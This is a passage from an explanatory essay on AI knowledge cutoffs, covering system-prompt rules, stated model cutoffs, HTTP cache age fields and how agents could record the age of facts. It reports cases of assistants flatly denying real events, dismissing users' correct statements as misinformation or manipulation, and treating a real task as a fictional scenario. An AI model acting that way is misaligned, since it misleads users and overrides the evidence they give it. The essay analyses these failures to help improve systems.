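- Claude should mention its cutoff only when it is relevant.

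The February and April 2026 prompts in Anthropic's *System Prompts* contain much the same rules at greater length, with earlier cutoffs. The rule against denying later events is sound, because a model with no record of an event after its cutoff has no evidence that the event didn't happen.

Anthropic also corrects single facts by hand. Several of these prompts direct Claude to one eating disorder helpline instead of another that has permanently closed. In a longer notice in the 30 October 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model that US export controls led the company to suspend two other models on 12 June and that it restored access on 1 July. Anthropic adds that Claude knows of these events only from the notice and that things may have changed since. The notice is undated, so Claude can't tell from it when Anthropic wrote it.

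Anthropic applies a stricter rule where an error could do serious harm. For doses of children's medicine, it tells Opus 5 to find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If the model can't search, it should not give a dose from memory. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a larger loss from an error makes a check worthwhile sooner.

These prompts cover only part of Claude's use. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for each current model and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on, and the prompts don't apply to developers who use Claude through its API. The published prompts also show only what Anthropic asks Claude to do, not how often Claude does it.

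OpenAI (2025) sets a more general rule in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The February 2025 version lists outdated information as one reason for a model to express uncertainty.

A wrong cutoff date in a prompt can make a model less useful. Users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* report that GPT-5.4 has a built-in prompt with the current date and a cutoff of June 2024, even when a developer supplies their own system prompt. The model then declined to confirm later facts. One user got news from as late as June 2025 without web search, so the wrong cutoff may have hidden a year of knowledge. But the examples in the thread rely on the model's own description of its prompt, which may be inaccurate.

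Even a correct date in the prompt has a limited effect. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a date changes the year a model states much more reliably than the year its verb tenses imply.

### Current stated cutoffs

The table lists developers' stated cutoffs for some models available in late 2026. The cutoffs come from Anthropic's prompts and *Models overview*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

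| Model | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | End of June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | End of May 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains |

Google DeepMind's entry is the most informative, because it shows that the model's knowledge ends at different times for different subjects. The two dates are 14 months apart, which makes a large difference for facts that change. If people hold a post for four years on average, the chance that the holder has changed by early December 2026 is about 16% if the model's knowledge ends at the end of March 2026, and 37% if it ends at the end of January 2025. But the model card doesn't list the domains with the earlier date, so a user can't tell which figure applies.

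Developers also use the word "cutoff" for different things. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives one date per model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that date is the end of the training data, which is later than the date up to which Anthropic considers the model's knowledge reliable.

### When assistants denied the present

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and couldn't convince it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. In The Hans India's account, *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, it repeatedly dismissed Karpathy's attempts to prove the date and suggested he was trying to mislead it. Once it could search, it accepted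 the year and wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

The model first assumed it was 2024 because of the age of its training data, and it couldn't look up the date without search. Its main fault was rejecting the evidence Karpathy gave it, which neither limitation explains. Some caution is reasonable, since a user can type any date. But people can only use a finished model after its training data ends, and they often use it for a year or more, so a model with data through 2024 should expect its users to be writing in 2025 or later.

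*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports similar behaviour when Gemini 3 Pro was asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. The summary of the model's reasoning described the task as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". The model had the date but didn't treat it as real. A commenter on *Gemini’s hypothetical present* speculates that this may be a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to take control of a model. Such text often makes strange claims about the model's situation, so a model might learn to distrust strange claims in general.

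The failures of 3 January 2026 had a different cause. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked four assistants about it a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time. Wired used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the search service Perplexity, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen". Perplexity also denied the capture, but Claude and Gemini did not, according to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

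Wired attributed the errors to the models' cutoffs (September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used). Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) instead attributes them to the automatic decision about when to search. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Perplexity's spokesperson gave a related explanation, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

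The missing search best explains the wrong information. The retest alone is weak evidence, because by 5 January there was far more news to find and OpenAI could have changed how ChatGPT decides to search. Other assistants' correct answers on the morning of ChatGPT's error are stronger evidence, since they show that an assistant could already get the news right.

However, the lack of a search doesn't justify a denial. ChatGPT could have replied that it had no information about that day. Perplexity included a date, writing that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", but the date did little good because Perplexity also dismissed the news, telling the user that such claims probably came from misinformation. Both assistants also gave too little weight to what the user told them.

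A less prominent case shows that this also happens with news that is months old. In Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a blogger describes telling ChatGPT on 22 April 2026 that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. Mamdani had taken office on 1 January, but ChatGPT insisted that the blogger was wrong. A search would have confirmed the claim, and ChatGPT's repeated denial again suggests that it distrusted the user.

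None of these cases shows how often assistants make such mistakes. People share striking failures and rarely post a transcript in which an assistant gets the year right. An assistant that answered ten million questions a day about current events and wrongly denied an event in one of every 100,000 answers would still produce 100 denials a day for people to post. Wired's test is more systematic because it put one question to four products at about the same time, but it covers only one event on one morning. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to ask many questions about recent changes at regular intervals, include false claims that an assistant should reject, and count all the answers.

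### Three ways to word an answer

Suppose a user asks on 14 September 2026 who heads Aldine Freight, and the assistant relies on the article about Petra Novak. It could word its answer in several ways:

| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | "Petra Novak is the chief executive of Aldine Freight." |
| General cutoff warning | "Petra Novak is the chief executive of Aldine Freight. My training data ends in September 2025, so this may be out of date." |
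| Specific statement | "Petra Novak became chief executive in March 2024, according to a trade magazine of 4 March 2024. The firm may have changed its leadership since then, and I have not checked its website. Please check before you send a contract." |

The bare claim gives the reader no reason to check it. The general warning does, but it applies equally to facts that rarely change, such as the capital of Alaska. A reader who sees it under every answer may learn to skip it, which is a good reason for Anthropic's rule that Claude should mention the cutoff only when it matters.

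The general warning can also make the evidence look newer than it is. A reader who counts from the cutoff would put the chance that Novak still holds the post at 79%, rather than the 53% calculated earlier from the article's date. The right figure may lie in between, because if Novak had been replaced before September 2025, the training text might have included the news. For a small firm, it might well not have included it, in which case the article's date is the better guide.

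The specific statement is the most useful to the reader, but an assistant can't always write one honestly. If it found the article through a search, the surrounding program can copy the date from the page. If the name comes from the weights, the model may have no reliable date, and an invented one would be worse than a general warning. It could still state that the date of its source is unknown and that it has not searched. Zhang and Choi's confidence adjustment could help decide which answers need such a sentence.

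A search can make the answer shorter and more useful: "Daniel Osei has been chief executive since 1 July 2026, according to the firm's website, which I checked today." The answer still distinguishes when the fact became true from when the assistant checked it.

No published study seems to have compared how readers respond to these three forms. Columbia Journalism Review worries that confident denials persuade users that somebody has manipulated them, but it did not measure this effect. The nearest evidence concerns expressions of uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they relied less on its wrong answers. Impersonal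 wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

A date might work differently. It can lower trust in an old answer, but it could also make a wrong answer look well researched. An experiment would have to include both current and outdated facts, because a warning that makes people doubt everything doesn't help them find the outdated ones.

### How web servers state the age of a response

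Programs have passed on the age of information for decades. Browsers and networks cache web responses to avoid fetching them from the original server every time. *HTTP Caching* (RFC 9111), the 2022 standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, sets out when a cache may reuse a stored response.

The server can send a *Date* field with the time it generated the response and a *max-age* value with the number of seconds for which others may reuse it. A cache that passes on a stored copy adds an *Age* field, its estimate of the seconds since the original server generated the response or last confirmed it. The next program calculates

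current age = max(time received − Date, Age + request time) + time held since

"Request time" is the delay between sending the request and receiving the response. The formula takes the larger of two estimates, which guards against some clock errors and caches that leave out the Age field. The copy is "fresh" while its current age is below its permitted lifetime.

Suppose a shop's server sends a page with a price at 12:00 and a max-age of 600 seconds. A cache passes the page to a shopping agent at 12:04 with an Age of 240. Three minutes later, the page's age is about 420 seconds, so the agent may still use the price. The copy becomes stale at 12:10. The agent can then check with the server whether the page has changed, and if it hasn't, the server can reply "not modified" without resending it. A shop can also require this check before every reuse with the instruction *no-cache*, which, despite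 its name, allows a cache to store the copy.

If the server gives no lifetime, a cache may estimate one. The standard gives 10% of the time since the page last changed as a typical choice, so a cache could reuse a page that has stayed the same for 100 days for another ten. This resembles the advice to put more trust in facts that have already lasted. It also works fairly well with the false Last-Modified dates that Thompson found, because if a server always gives the time of the visit as the date, the estimated lifetime is close to zero and the cache checks again.

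The standard also dropped an older *Warning* field, which could mark a response as stale. Few programs had sent the field or shown it to users.

These fields describe the response rather than the facts in it. If a server rebuilds the 2015 profile of Lars Holm for today's visitor, the response has today's date and an age of zero. "Not modified" means only that the page is the same as before, and its facts may be out of date. The publisher also chooses the max-age, and may base it more on server load than on how fast the facts change.

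### What agents could pass on

It would help agents if information kept a record of its age when one program passed it to another, but messages between agents usually don't include one. Even a single conversation can mix information of different ages. Anthropic tells Claude that users can switch models partway through one, so an earlier message that gives a different training cutoff may be accurate.

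Suppose one agent retrieves the article about Novak on 16 September 2026 and passes the name to another agent. It could send the following fields along with it:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Statement | Petra Novak heads Aldine Freight |
| Source and publication date | Trade magazine, 4 March 2024 |
| Start of valid time | 1 March 2024 |
| End of valid time | Unknown |
| Retrieved | 16 September 2026 |
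| Last confirmed by a newer source | Never |
| Check due | 18 May 2024 |

The last date is based on the 75-day wait from the earlier example. The second agent can see that the check is more than two years overdue. It should pass these dates on unchanged unless it finds newer evidence, since rereading the same article adds no new evidence about the job. Including the address and date of an archived copy, as in a Robust Link, would let a later reader inspect the source. The dates also need clear labels, because Oh and colleagues found that smaller models can mistake a collection date for the date of the facts.

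Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect assistants with tools and data. In its June 2025 version, a server can attach an optional *lastModified* time to a resource or a piece of content. That version has no standard field for when a fact was true, when somebody last confirmed it, or how long a program may reuse a tool's result. Developers can define such fields for their own tools, but other developers' programs may not recognise them, and the application decides whether the model sees them. The protocol's maintainers revise it often, so developers should check the current version before adding their own fields.

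Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for messages between agents, can record the time of a task's latest status. If an agent finishes its task on 16 September 2026 and returns Novak's name based on evidence from March 2024, the recorded time shows only when the agent finished.
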